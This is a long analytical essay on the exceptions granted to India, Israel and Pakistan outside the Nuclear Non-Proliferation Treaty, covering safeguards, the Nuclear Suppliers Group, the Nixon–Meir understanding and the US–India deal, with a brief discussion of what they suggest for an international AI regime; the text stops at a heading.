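# Exceptions for States Outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Their Lessons for an AI Regime

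## The rules from which India, Israel and Pakistan were excepted

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most states renounce nuclear weapons in return for access to civil nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Carl Robichaud, a grant-maker on nuclear risk, put the number of parties at 191 in the magazine Asterisk in 2023. The Stimson Center (2018), a research institute in Washington, listed five states outside the treaty: India, Israel, Pakistan, South Sudan, and North Korea, which joined and then withdrew. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. They are holdouts, states that have the capability a regime exists to control but stay outside that regime.

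Powerful governments have traded with India, Israel and Pakistan, armed them or declined to punish them. People who work on nuclear policy still disagree about whether this weakened the rules for everyone else, and anyone who designs an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) will face a similar question.

### The bargain and the 1967 line

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), sets out the bargain in a few articles. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help states without them to make any. Under Article II, every other party promises not to make or acquire them. Article III requires only the parties without weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Article IV affirms a right to civil nuclear energy and commits the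 parties to share equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but sets no deadline.

A state's obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty depend on whether it is a nuclear-weapon state, which Article IX defines as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that test. No other state can, because the date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature. India first exploded a device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998. By Robichaud's account, Israel secretly built a bomb in 1967, but even if it had done so a year earlier, it would not have qualified without exploding one. All three are therefore non-nuclear-weapon states under the treaty and could join only by giving up their bombs.

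France and China had nuclear arsenals but stayed outside the treaty for more than two decades. Both joined in 1992 and kept their weapons, because they had tested before the treaty's cutoff date. Hibbs (2024) reports in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* that nuclear leaders in India and Pakistan call this discrimination by rich states against poor ones. The complaint has some force, since the cutoff rewards only early testing. But letting later testers keep their weapons too would have given states a reason to test.

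Changing the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state is close to impossible. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked inspectorate. The same states must then ratify it. So any exception for India, Israel and Pakistan had to be made outside the treaty.

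Four other states gave up nuclear weapons to join the treaty. South Africa dismantled six warheads in 1989, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil in exchange for economic and security assistance. A state that stays outside the treaty, keeps its weapons and still gets civil nuclear trade has better terms than those four had.

### What inspectors can see

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that the IAEA uses to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Full-scope safeguards, also called comprehensive safeguards, apply to all of a state's nuclear material. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the standard model for these agreements. Item-specific safeguards apply only to a chosen reactor or shipment, so a state can run a bomb programme elsewhere without breaking the agreement.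 India, Israel and Pakistan have this narrower kind. The IAEA's conclusion about the three states for 2024 covered only the items under safeguards, according to the trade site Energy Jobline (2025).

The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but they accept some voluntarily. Britain's agreement (UK government, 2018) lets it remove facilities from the list of those under safeguards for reasons of national security.

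Even full-scope safeguards could miss undeclared activity, because inspectors worked mainly from what a state declared. In the early 1990s it emerged that Iraq had a covert weapons programme and that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary further agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. As of 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 191 states with some form of safeguards agreement in force, 144 of which also had an Additional Protocol.

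The Protocol allows inspectors to draw a broader conclusion about a state's nuclear material. For 2024, according to a table from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both full-scope safeguards and a Protocol. For states with full-scope safeguards alone, it concluded at most that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

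### The suppliers and their 1992 rule

Article III also bars parties from selling nuclear material, or equipment specially made for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply. For two decades exporters took this to require safeguards only on the items they sold, and they kept selling to India and Pakistan on that basis.

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran on heavy water from the United States. Both countries had meant their help for peaceful purposes. The reactor was under no safeguards, partly because the deal predated the IAEA (Stewart, *Finally a functional regime*, 2025). The United States responded by convening the other main nuclear exporters in London in 1975: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany. These seven countries formed what became the Nuclear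 Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 participating governments.

France had itself refused to sign the treaty, but the Americans needed it in the group because Japan and West Germany were unlikely to take part without it. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how Kissinger, then US secretary of state, won the French over. In April 1975 he promised in writing that the group would decide by consensus, that no decision would apply to contracts already signed, and that the meetings would be confidential. The consensus rule, which still governs the NSG, was thus a concession to a powerful state outside the treaty.

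Canada wanted suppliers to demand full-scope safeguards from every buyer. French officials answered that this was "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations", and the proposal failed. The guidelines of the 1970s required safeguards only on what suppliers sold, and after 1977 the full group did not meet again until 1991. Stewart blames the French refusal for leaving the group incomplete and describes how this slowed controls on inverters, electrical devices with many ordinary uses that also drive the centrifuges for enriching uranium. Britain had information by 1976 that Pakistan was seeking inverters, but with no working forum it had to approach the other manufacturing countries one at a time. France was not the only cause. Stewart also presents evidence that the Carter administration turned its attention to reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from spent fuel, and pursued that issue outside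 the group.

The discovery of Iraq's programme and France's decision in 1991 to join the treaty broke the deadlock. On 3 April 1992, 27 governments declared that they would require full-scope safeguards on all current and future nuclear activities as a condition of any significant new nuclear export to a non-nuclear-weapon state. The policy appears in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *1992 Public statement Warsaw* (1992). It again used the treaty's definition of a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it covered India and Pakistan whether or not they had bombs. A state with a weapons programme cannot put all its nuclear material under inspection without ending the programme. The rule therefore worked as an accession condition, something a state must accept before it may receive a regime's benefits, and it applied even to states that had never signed the treaty.

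The written rule has exceptions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) allow exports essential to the safe operation of an existing safeguarded plant. They also exempt contracts made before 3 April 1992 and, for a supplier that accepted the guidelines later, contracts made before it accepted them. China, for example, joined the group only in 2004.

The guidelines are weakly enforced because they have no legal force of their own and each government licenses its own exports. According to the group's own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), it does not vote on individual sales. The other members therefore cannot stop a government from interpreting an existing rule loosely. Any one government can also block a new rule, because changes to the guidelines need unanimous consent.

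### Four kinds of exception

"The exception" for nuclear holdouts covers at least four different practices, though people often speak of it as one.

A **waiver** is a formal decision that a rule will not apply to a named state. The NSG gave India one in 2008. A waiver is public and can carry conditions. Every participant has to consent, so each can ask for something in return.

**Tolerance** means that governments know what a holdout is doing and leave it unpunished. The National Security Archive notes that Kissinger acquiesced in Israel's nuclear programme while he worked to curb Pakistan's. Because tolerance involves no decision, nobody has to defend it in a meeting and other states have no text to cite, but nobody has an occasion to attach conditions either.

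With **grandfathering**, a supplier claims that a deal is exempt because it predates the rule or the supplier's acceptance of the rule. China has defended its reactor sales to Pakistan this way. Such an exception should shrink as old contracts expire, and the guidelines commit suppliers to bring those contracts under the full-scope rule as early as possible. In practice, the exception's scope depends largely on who decides what the old contract covered.

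**Admission by general criteria** means that the group sets requirements for new members and admits any state that meets them. None of the three has entered the NSG this way. According to Hibbs, China and Pakistan argue for this approach, while India wants a decision based only on its own record. A criterion can be worded generally and still fit only the states its drafters had in mind, as the 1967 cutoff does. A useful test of whether a criterion is general in practice is whether a state could meet it by changing what it does from now on.

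### What an exception could do to a regime

An exception could weaken a regime in three ways.

Other states may *claim the same treatment*, having seen that an important enough state can benefit from refusing to join the treaty and waiting. Evidence for this effect would be a government citing the exception and then obtaining supplies or a status that others had previously denied it. Claims that failed or that predated the exception would be evidence against this effect. Speeches alone prove little, since an aggrieved government will use any argument available.

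Existing members may *refuse new duties*. The Additional Protocol offers a way to check this, because each state chooses whether to accept it. Strong evidence would be a state with a substantial nuclear industry that had been moving towards the Protocol, stopped, and gave the exception as its reason. If such states kept signing, that would be evidence against it. The total number of states with a Protocol is a poor measure because it includes states without a nuclear industry. Timor-Leste, for example, has no reactors but brought a Protocol into force in 2024, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

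Another possibility is that *joining loses its reward*. If a holdout can buy reactors and keep its bombs, a member may wonder what it gained by renouncing them. Almost every state is already in the NPT, so the damage would show up among members, as withdrawals, threats of withdrawal or quiet preparation for a weapons option. If members stayed in the treaty without such hedging, that would be evidence against this effect. The size of the loss depends largely on why states gave up the bomb. Robichaud argues that most weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it, and that alliance guarantees and a growing norm reinforced that choice. If that is right, reactor sales were never the main reward and the loss is modest.

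There are also three ways in which an exception could help.

An exception could bring partial inspection to a state that would otherwise have none. The best measure of this gain is the number of plants that the state built for itself, had kept closed to inspectors, and then opened to the IAEA. Imported reactors count for much less, since their suppliers would have insisted on safeguards anyway. The exception could even do net harm if foreign fuel for civil reactors left more domestic uranium free for weapons.

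An exception could give the holdout *a stake in the rules*, so that it tightens its export controls and declines to sell enrichment technology. Good evidence of this would be a change in conduct after the exception that requires the state to give something up. A promise to continue what it already did would not be evidence, and obstructing the rules from inside would be evidence against it. France is the closest earlier case, but it is hard to interpret. It had a seat from 1975 and used it to block the most important rule, then accepted that rule in the early 1990s. Stewart attributes the change to Iraq and the end of the Cold War, which would mean that the seat itself had little effect.

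Finally, an exception could *end a rule that had failed to change the state's conduct*. Suppliers restricted exports to India and Pakistan from the 1970s onward. Both continued their programmes, partly through trade that broke the suppliers' guidelines, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. If their programmes would have followed the same path without the restrictions, dropping the rule gave up little. It gave up more if the restrictions had kept an arsenal smaller than it would otherwise have been, or if the state was close to conceding when the pressure stopped. A rule that fails to disarm a state can still slow its programme and discourage other states from following its example.

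An AI regime, meaning an international agreement or agency that would limit or inspect the development of the most capable AI systems, would face the same choice as soon as a state that builds such systems rejected the conditions of entry. OpenAI's founders wrote in 2023 that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, and Robichaud suggested starting with computing power, since large server clusters can be found and observed. If members had to open their clusters to inspectors and a country with a great many clusters refused, the others could exclude it and lose any chance to inspect, or admit it on lighter terms that allowed some inspection, knowing that every other member would read those terms. Robichaud also warned in Asterisk that the nuclear comparison breaks down quickly, because there was no agreement on which AI activities were unsafe, and civilian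 systems worried safety experts as much as military ones. A state seeking an exemption may also have more bargaining power than India, Israel and Pakistan did, because they were outside a treaty that the strongest nuclear powers had already made, while an AI regime might be impossible without the state asking to be exempted.

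## Israel: tolerance without a formal exemption

Israel never asked a group of states for an exemption, and no government ever announced one. Its exception came out of an argument inside Richard Nixon's administration in 1969, the year after the NPT opened for signature. Most of what historians know about it comes from American government papers declassified decades later.

Israel began secretly building a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958, and American officials worked out its purpose in December 1960. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson then arranged yearly visits by American experts, meant to confirm that Israel was not making weapons. The Israelis concealed their work well, according to Cohen and Burr (2006), in *Israel crosses the threshold*. By late 1966 Israel could make a bomb, but it decided not to test one. The visits were weak partly by American choice. The experts who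 went in July 1969 complained that their own government "is not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort", as documents in the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) show.

### The argument over the Phantoms

In November 1968 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, tried to use a sale of F-4 Phantom jets to get Israel to sign the NPT. Israel had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East, and Warnke asked the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what the word meant. Rabin answered that a state introduced a weapon by testing it or announcing it. Warnke held that possession was enough, and he took Rabin's answer to mean that Israel already had a weapon. President Johnson told Warnke to back off, so each government wrote its own definition into the letters that closed the sale. In its letter, the United States kept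 the right to cancel the sale if Israel came to possess a nuclear weapon.

Warnke stayed on briefly under Nixon and urged the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, to put heavy pressure on Israel. *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* (Burr and Cohen 2014) traces the debate that followed to Warnke's memo. Laird asked for a high-level meeting, but Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, instead ordered a policy study, National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40), on 11 April 1969. Kissinger left the government's arms control agency out of the study, perhaps because its director might have sided with Laird.

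The study is in a declassified file with a later memo to Nixon by the undersecretary of state, Richardson (1969), *Israel's Nuclear Program*. The State and Defense departments agreed that Israel should sign the NPT and promise not to build nuclear weapons, but disagreed about how to get it to do so. Defense wanted to threaten Israel's arms supply from the start and put the chance of avoiding a public confrontation at about 75%. State thought the threat could backfire, since an Israel short of conventional weapons would have more reason to want nuclear ones. It also wanted to save American leverage for a peace settlement with the Arabs. State proposed to start with persuasion and reconsider sanctions before September.

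Even the officials who favoured pressure were willing to relax the treaty's terms for Israel. The State Department would have let Israel sign on the tacit understanding that it complied as long as it did not finish making an explosive device. David Packard, Laird's deputy, told a review meeting in June that if Israel signed and promised not to deploy weapons, "we could live with a secret research and development program". Either arrangement would also have been an exception, but for a country inside the treaty. The State Department's version included a commitment to negotiate inspections with the IAEA.

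By July most of the senior officials involved supported putting pressure on Israel. Packard's plan was to tell Rabin, if he stonewalled, that Israel was putting its future arms requests in doubt. Packard said the Pentagon's leaders, Richardson, the CIA director and Kissinger all backed this. He warned Laird that failing to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". Joseph Sisco, the State Department's senior official for the Middle East, was among the doubters. He had written in April that using arms deliveries as leverage would be "futile and probably counterproductive".

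*Declassified Nixon-era Documents Show US Eager to Curb Israeli Nuclear Ambitions* (Israel365 News, 2015) quotes a memo of 19 July in which Kissinger told Nixon that Israel would take the United States seriously only if Washington was prepared to withhold something Israel badly needed. But if Washington withheld the Phantoms and Israel complained in public, the administration would have to explain why, and so reveal the Israeli bomb to the world. Kissinger thought public knowledge was "almost as dangerous as possession itself", because it might lead the Soviet Union to offer the Arabs a nuclear guarantee. He wrote that the United States wanted, at a minimum, to keep Israeli possession from becoming "an established international fact", a passage also quoted in *Newly released documents show US attempts to halt Israeli nuclear weapons program* (Ynetnews).

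Nixon allowed Richardson and Packard to meet Rabin but refused to let them make the jets conditional on his answers. On 29 July they asked Rabin for Israel's decision on the NPT, a promise that "non-introduction" meant non-possession, and a promise not to produce or deploy the Jericho, a missile able to carry a nuclear warhead. Rabin did not answer any of these requests, and the officials had no leverage to press him.

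Nobody has found a document in which Nixon explains his decision, but he was generally lukewarm about the NPT. In February 1969 his White House had forbidden officials to plan any pressure on other countries to sign it. Morton Halperin, who worked for Kissinger at the time, told Cohen and Burr that Kissinger expected any country with major security problems to try to get the bomb and thought the United States should not interfere.

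### What Nixon and Meir agreed

Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, met alone in the Oval Office on 26 September 1969. Historians have found no record of the conversation in either country's archives. Nixon told the American ambassador to Israel that he had dictated one, but when officials asked Kissinger for it, he wrote "have never seen" on their request.

In the autumn, Kissinger reminded Nixon in writing that the president had told Meir his main concern was that Israel make "no visible introduction of nuclear weapons" and start no test programme. This followed Rabin's 1968 definition of "introduction" and dropped Warnke's. Anything else about what Nixon and Meir told each other is inference. Cohen and Burr think Meir probably admitted that Israel had reached a weapons capability, and possibly assured Nixon that it regarded the bomb as a last resort, though they call this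 informed speculation. It is at least plausible, since the State Department had just advised Nixon that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb".

On 15 October Rabin formally answered Richardson. He said a decision on the NPT would have to wait for a new Israeli government. He defined "introduction" as changing from a non-nuclear-weapon country into a nuclear-weapon country, wording he said followed the treaty's. He also said Israel would not deploy missiles for at least three years because of a French arms embargo and other factors.

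Kissinger presented this to Nixon as favorably as he could. He said that the United States could now put on record an Israeli assurance to remain a non-nuclear state as the treaty defines one, and that this supplied "a rationale for standing down". The assurance was weak because the treaty's 1967 cutoff meant that Israel could never become a nuclear-weapon state in the treaty's sense. Read literally, Israel could not break the promise whatever it built. The missile pledge conceded little if the embargo had already caused the delay, and Richardson took it as confirmation that Israel meant to deploy the Jericho eventually.

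On 23 February 1970 Rabin went alone to Kissinger's office and told him that, in light of Nixon's talk with Meir, Israel "has no intention to sign the NPT". He also asked for an assurance that Washington would not tie arms sales to the treaty. Kissinger was noncommittal and said he would pass the message on. The White House then ended the visits to Dimona without telling the officials who arranged them, one of whom was still trying to schedule the next trip as late as June 1970.

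### What the silence protected

Israel's policy since then, known as nuclear ambiguity or opacity, is to neither confirm nor deny that it has nuclear weapons. The policy works as an exception only as long as the United States also declines to say what it knows. In 1975 a congressman asked the State Department about Israel's capabilities. The CIA believed that Israel had already produced weapons, but State Department officials wanted a vaguer reply because a plain one, if it leaked, "would have the effect of fact". After Congress passed sanctions laws in 1976 and 1977, openly acknowledging a friendly state's nuclear activities could also put American aid to that state at risk.

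Because of this silence, other governments had no public decision to cite as a precedent. Washington also did not have to explain why Israel deserved an exception, which would have given other states a standard to measure themselves against.

It did less to stop the United States from repeating the bargain. A review of Rabinowitz's *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* describes similar informal deals with South Africa and Pakistan, in which American officials overlooked each country's nuclear program as long as the country did not test a weapon.

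In return, Israel has never announced a bomb or openly tested one. Cohen and Burr judge that it kept its side of the understanding despite real sacrifice and risk, and that it avoided any public display of its nuclear capability even in the worst hours of the 1973 war. It is less clear how much of this restraint was due to the Americans, because Israel had decided against a test in 1966, three years before Nixon met Meir. The understanding gave later Israeli governments a reason to keep to that decision. The understanding set no known limit on the size of the arsenal, which unofficial estimates put at about 80 warheads by 2014, and it left Dimona without inspectors.

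### The price at the NPT's conferences

Other countries had no part in the bargain, but Arab governments could demand concessions over it whenever the United States needed their votes. Their best chance came in 1995, when the NPT's initial 25-year term ended and its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. The Clinton administration wanted an indefinite extension. Egypt, which had ratified the treaty in 1981, announced that it would not support this unless Israel joined.

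*Extending the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Feldman, 1995) covers the campaign up to two months before the conference. Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, complained to an Israeli newspaper that Israel's failure to sign, and American acceptance of it, raised suspicions. American officials asked Israel to state that it might join the treaty one day, but did not ask it to join.

The conference adopted three decisions and a resolution on the Middle East. The resolution called on every state in the region still outside the treaty to join and to accept full-scope safeguards. It also called for a Middle East zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and of the missiles to deliver them. The treaty's three depositaries, the United States, Britain and Russia, sponsored the resolution, so Washington was now publicly committed to a goal it had privately stopped pursuing in 1970.

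Egypt's *Implementation of the resolution of 1995 on the Middle East* (2000) describes the resolution as instrumental in letting the conference extend the treaty without a vote. This is a narrower claim than that the resolution saved the treaty, since Egypt also notes that a majority already favoured permanent extension. The resolution spared the sponsors a roll call in which Arab states would have opposed making the treaty permanent. This mattered because a permanent treaty looks weaker if a whole region has voted against it.

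Three Middle Eastern states were outside the NPT at the time of the conference. The United Arab Emirates joined later in 1995 and Oman in 1997, which left only Israel.

Arab governments spent the next twenty years trying to get the resolution carried out. In 2010 the treaty's members agreed to hold a conference on the zone by 2012, but it never met. A Finnish diplomat got Israel and the Arab League states through five rounds of talks in Switzerland in 2013 and 2014, but they could not agree on an agenda. At the 2015 review conference the Arab League asked for a deadline and a new special representative. The United States, Britain and Canada refused (Davenport 2015, *UN Acts on Mideast Zone Amid Doubts*). Because decisions there need consensus, the conference ended without an agreed final document. The United States and Britain, two of the resolution's three sponsors in 1995, had thus blocked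 a plan for carrying it out in a dispute about Israel, which does not belong to the treaty.

Arab states were not united behind Egypt's approach. An official from a Persian Gulf state told Davenport that the 2015 conference had "killed the small seed of cooperation" from the Swiss talks, and that there would be no progress unless another Arab country challenged Egypt for leadership of the issue.

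### Would Egypt have accepted more?

Egypt has also cited Israel as its reason for refusing to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Additional Protocol. When negotiators finished the convention's text in 1992, Egypt organised an Arab League boycott that was to last until Israel at least committed to signing the NPT. On the Additional Protocol, Egypt's foreign minister, Ahmed Aboul Gheit, said in a speech delivered by his deputy that Egypt "will not accept any additional commitment" while Israel stays outside the NPT, according to AP's *Egypt refuses to sign additional UN nuclear protocols for stricter inspections*.

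There is good reason to doubt that Israel explains all of this. During the 1979 peace negotiations, Egypt suggested that Israel sign the NPT. Israel refused, and Egypt then ratified the treaty anyway. According to Feldman, President Sadat had decided to give up a nuclear option and rely on economic development and close ties with the United States. So Egypt accepted a much heavier obligation than the Protocol when it saw enough to gain, even though Israel was still outside the treaty.

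In the same speech, the deputy minister gave a simpler reason for refusing the Protocol: signing is voluntary. He also complained that countries exporting nuclear fuel wanted buyers to promise not to enrich uranium. In 2005 the IAEA had disclosed that it was investigating Egypt's past nuclear research, which it concluded was not aimed at weapons. Egypt might therefore not have wanted wider inspections, regardless of what Israel did.

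Egypt has also signed but not ratified the bans on biological weapons and nuclear tests and the treaty for a nuclear-free Africa, according to Mamdouh's *Egypt and the WMDFZ in the Middle East*. Egypt says it is withholding ratification as leverage over Israel. Mamdouh suspects that its motives are less straightforward. Feldman suggests that Egypt saw the nuclear issue as a way to regain leadership of the Arab world, because by late 1994 the peace process was moving ahead without it. Many Gulf and North African states faced the same Israeli nuclear weapons but still broke with the boycott of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

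The best evidence that Egypt meant what it said is that by January 1995 Mubarak had reduced his demand to a promise that Israel would sign the treaty. A government that wanted only an excuse would have had little reason to make its demand easier to meet, although the United States was also pressing Egypt hard to soften its position.

Egypt would probably have joined the chemical weapons ban in the 1990s if Israel had firmly committed to the NPT. The evidence that the exception kept Egypt out of the Protocol is much weaker. Egypt cited the exception as a reason, but there is no sign that it had been moving towards the Protocol and then stopped.

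Israel's own decision not to sign the NPT would have caused complaints even without American tolerance, so it is also easy to blame that tolerance for too much. If Nixon had withheld the Phantoms and Israel had still refused to sign, Egypt would have had nearly the same complaint in 1995, without the part about the United States.

### Did tolerance prevent something worse?

The American defence of the bargain is that the real alternative was open Israeli testing. In *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, Rabinowitz and Miller (2015) argue that Washington tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from acquiring nuclear weapons and, when that failed, tried to prevent further steps such as testing. They reject the common view that it did little about friendly states' nuclear weapons. Bell (2023) reports that scholars count the deals that kept these arsenals opaque among the successes of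 American non-proliferation policy.

The 1969 study's mistaken predictions lend this defence some support. The study predicted that if Israel remained unwilling to sign after most countries had done so, the Arab states would refuse to ratify the NPT and a number of African and Asian countries would probably follow. It also predicted that an Israeli decision to arm would give Japan and perhaps Australia a new argument for staying out. Israel had the bomb and stayed out, but Japan, Australia and the Arab states of the Middle East all joined. Perhaps joining was easier because Israel never announced its weapons, so no Arab government had to sign away its own nuclear option in the face of a declared Israeli arsenal.

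It is harder to show that silence also prevented an arms race. The same officials estimated that Egypt would need at least fifteen years to build even a rudimentary nuclear force without direct help from a nuclear power, and they thought the Soviet Union was extremely unlikely to give that help. So for a long time there may have been no race to prevent. Secret programmes also appeared in the region. Explaining her government's vote against an Arab resolution on the zone at the UN in 2015, Israel's representative complained that the resolution ignored violations of NPT obligations by Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Those violations also make it difficult to argue that ambiguity kept Israel's neighbours from seeking nuclear weapons.

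Israel defends its position more by citing its own security than by arguing that the position is good for the treaty. Shimon Peres, its foreign minister in the mid-1990s, said Israel should keep the "fog" around its capabilities if it was part of the country's deterrent. Israeli leaders argued that peace had to come before disarmament. They also had a strong practical argument against relying on inspections, which had missed Iraq's weapons programme.

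Egypt answered that the region could not wait for peace before dealing with the nuclear danger. Mubarak's adviser Osama el-Baz warned that if countries in the region believed Israel had these weapons, they might "follow suit". This is a serious problem for the defence of ambiguity. Ambiguity deters Israel's enemies only if they believe Israel has the bomb, and if they believe that, they have much the same military reason to respond as they would if Israel announced it. Israel's silence removes the public pressure on Arab leaders to respond at once, which probably helps a good deal in a crisis but less over fifty years.

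The silence has also made the problem harder to negotiate. Cohen and Burr argue that nobody can properly discuss a nuclear-free Middle East, or a revised regime that includes Israel, while Israel's weapons officially do not exist. They were writing in 2006, when Washington was negotiating a nuclear deal with India. They thought the proposed deal was problematic but better in one respect than Nixon's approach to Israel, because it dealt openly with a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty.

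## The US–India agreement: what India gave and what it received

The deal that Washington was negotiating with India in 2006 began on 18 July 2005, when President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh exchanged promises in a joint statement (Bush and Singh, 2005). Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law, and friendly governments to change international rules, so that India could buy reactors and fuel while staying outside the NPT. Singh promised to separate India's civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and open the civilian ones to the IAEA. India would also sign an Additional Protocol, continue its pause in nuclear testing, tighten export controls and keep enrichment and reprocessing technology away from states that lacked it. It would work towards a treaty to end the production of fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) for bombs.

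Bush described India as "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology", a phrase that avoided the treaty's two categories. The Indian analyst P. R. Chari (2006) thought his government had every reason to celebrate, and wrote in *Parsing the Separation Plan* that India had won recognition as a "quasi nuclear weapon state". Under American law, however, India was still a non-nuclear-weapon state, as Bush (2008) confirmed in *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Proposed Agreement for Cooperation*.

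### What India gave

Singh's government presented its separation plan to parliament in March 2006. The plan, set out in the Indian Ministry of External Affairs' *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), offered 14 of India's 22 power reactors for inspection by 2014. Only eight of the 14 were a new concession. India had built those eight itself and kept them closed to inspectors. Another four were already under safeguards, and the remaining two were imports under construction at Kudankulam that would have needed safeguards anyway.

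Those eight had a combined capacity of 1,760 megawatts. The eight that India kept outside safeguards had 2,350 megawatts, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India ratifies an additional protocol* (2014). The panel estimated that these unsafeguarded reactors could produce about 1,250 kilograms of reactor-grade plutonium a year. In 2006, an interviewer asked Anil Kakodkar, chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, whether two research reactors could meet the country's "strategic need for plutonium". He answered that India needed additional capacity from power reactors.

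India also excluded its two fast breeders, reactors that can produce more plutonium than they consume, because it said the technology was still at the research stage. The panel calculated that the larger one could make up to 140 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. India kept its enrichment plants outside safeguards too, and offered inspectors access to only one reprocessing plant, and only during particular production runs. It did agree that in 2010 it would close CIRUS, the Canadian-supplied reactor that made the plutonium for its 1974 test. The closure ended the reactor's plutonium production but also meant India never had to open it to inspectors. The plan also listed nine research institutes as civilian, but the ministry itself called them "safeguards-irrelevant".

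The plan did not bind India. The ministry described the choice of plants as "solely an Indian determination" and kept the right to decide whether any future reactor was civilian. It added that the deal had never been meant to constrain India's military programme.

India's promise became binding one plant at a time, through a safeguards agreement that the IAEA's board approved in August 2008 and that took effect in May 2009. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) lets India add a plant to the list of safeguarded plants "on the basis of its sole determination". Once a plant is listed, India may not use it or the nuclear material in it for any military purpose. The list was blank in the draft that India released in July 2008. India offered six of its eight home-built reactors in 2009 and 2010 and scheduled the last two for 2014.

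India cannot cancel its IAEA safeguards agreement on its own. Under the closing clauses of *Full Text of the India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the agreement lasts until safeguards have ended on every item under its rules, or until both parties agree to terminate it. The preamble leaves some doubt, because it allows India to take "corrective measures" to keep civilian reactors running if foreign fuel stops, without saying what those measures are. India could argue that they include taking a reactor out of safeguards. The main text makes that argument difficult, because it gives the purpose of safeguards as preventing the withdrawal of material from civilian use "at any time". Opening the eight reactors to safeguards was India's most substantial concession, because it was new, became legally binding and would be hard to reverse.

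The Additional Protocol was a much smaller concession. India signed it in 2009 and brought it into force on 25 July 2014, according to the IAEA's *India's Additional Protocol Enters Into Force* (2014). The standard version has 30 reporting obligations. The International Panel on Fissile Materials could find only one new obligation in India's version, which is to report exports of more than 10 tons of uranium or 20 tons of thorium a year to states without nuclear weapons. The protocol is legally binding, but India would gain little by reversing it.

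Arms Control Law's *India Finally Ratifies its Additional Protocol, but Does it Mean Anything?* (2014) quotes a leaked American cable from February 2009, which reported that IAEA lawyers and inspectors had drafted a fuller protocol and India had stripped out much of it. The officials felt they had wasted their time. A reader of the blog defended India, arguing that the standard protocol exists to find undeclared material in states that must declare all of it, and that the search would have little point in India, which openly keeps material outside inspection. This is a fair reply to the charge that India cheated, but it also means that the promise of an Additional Protocol, which sounded substantial in 2005, could never have given inspectors in India what it gives them elsewhere.

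In March 2006, eight months after the joint statement, the ministry listed India's other commitments as already fulfilled. Most of them required India to continue what it was doing. For example, India had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, and Mukherjee (2008), in *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*, described its testing moratorium as "voluntary" and "unilateral". India was free to end it at any time. The bill's sponsor described a stronger commitment in the Congressional Record's *United States And India Nuclear Cooperation Promotion Act Of 2006*, telling the House that India would "agree not to test nuclear weapons".

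India's existing policy also included not exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology and supporting a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. Mukherjee wanted that ban to be universal, verifiable and negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament. India could therefore keep producing the material until other countries had agreed to a treaty, and could then refuse to sign it.

Export controls are the hardest item to classify. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Enhancing India's Role in the Global Nonproliferation Regime* (2010), India's parliament passed a law in May 2005 that made unauthorised possession, export or transit of weapons-related technology a crime and made company managers liable. The law came two months before the joint statement, so it was not strictly part of what India gave in exchange. But the two governments had been negotiating over technology since January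 2004, and India may have passed the law with a larger deal in mind. Within a year India had also matched its control lists to those of the NSG and of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missiles. A later parliament could repeal the law, although a serious breach of either group's guidelines would put American nuclear exports at risk.

In 2008 India also formally committed itself to buying American reactors. Tellis (2023) complained in *Completing the U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Agreement* that India had yet to do so.

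### What the United States gave

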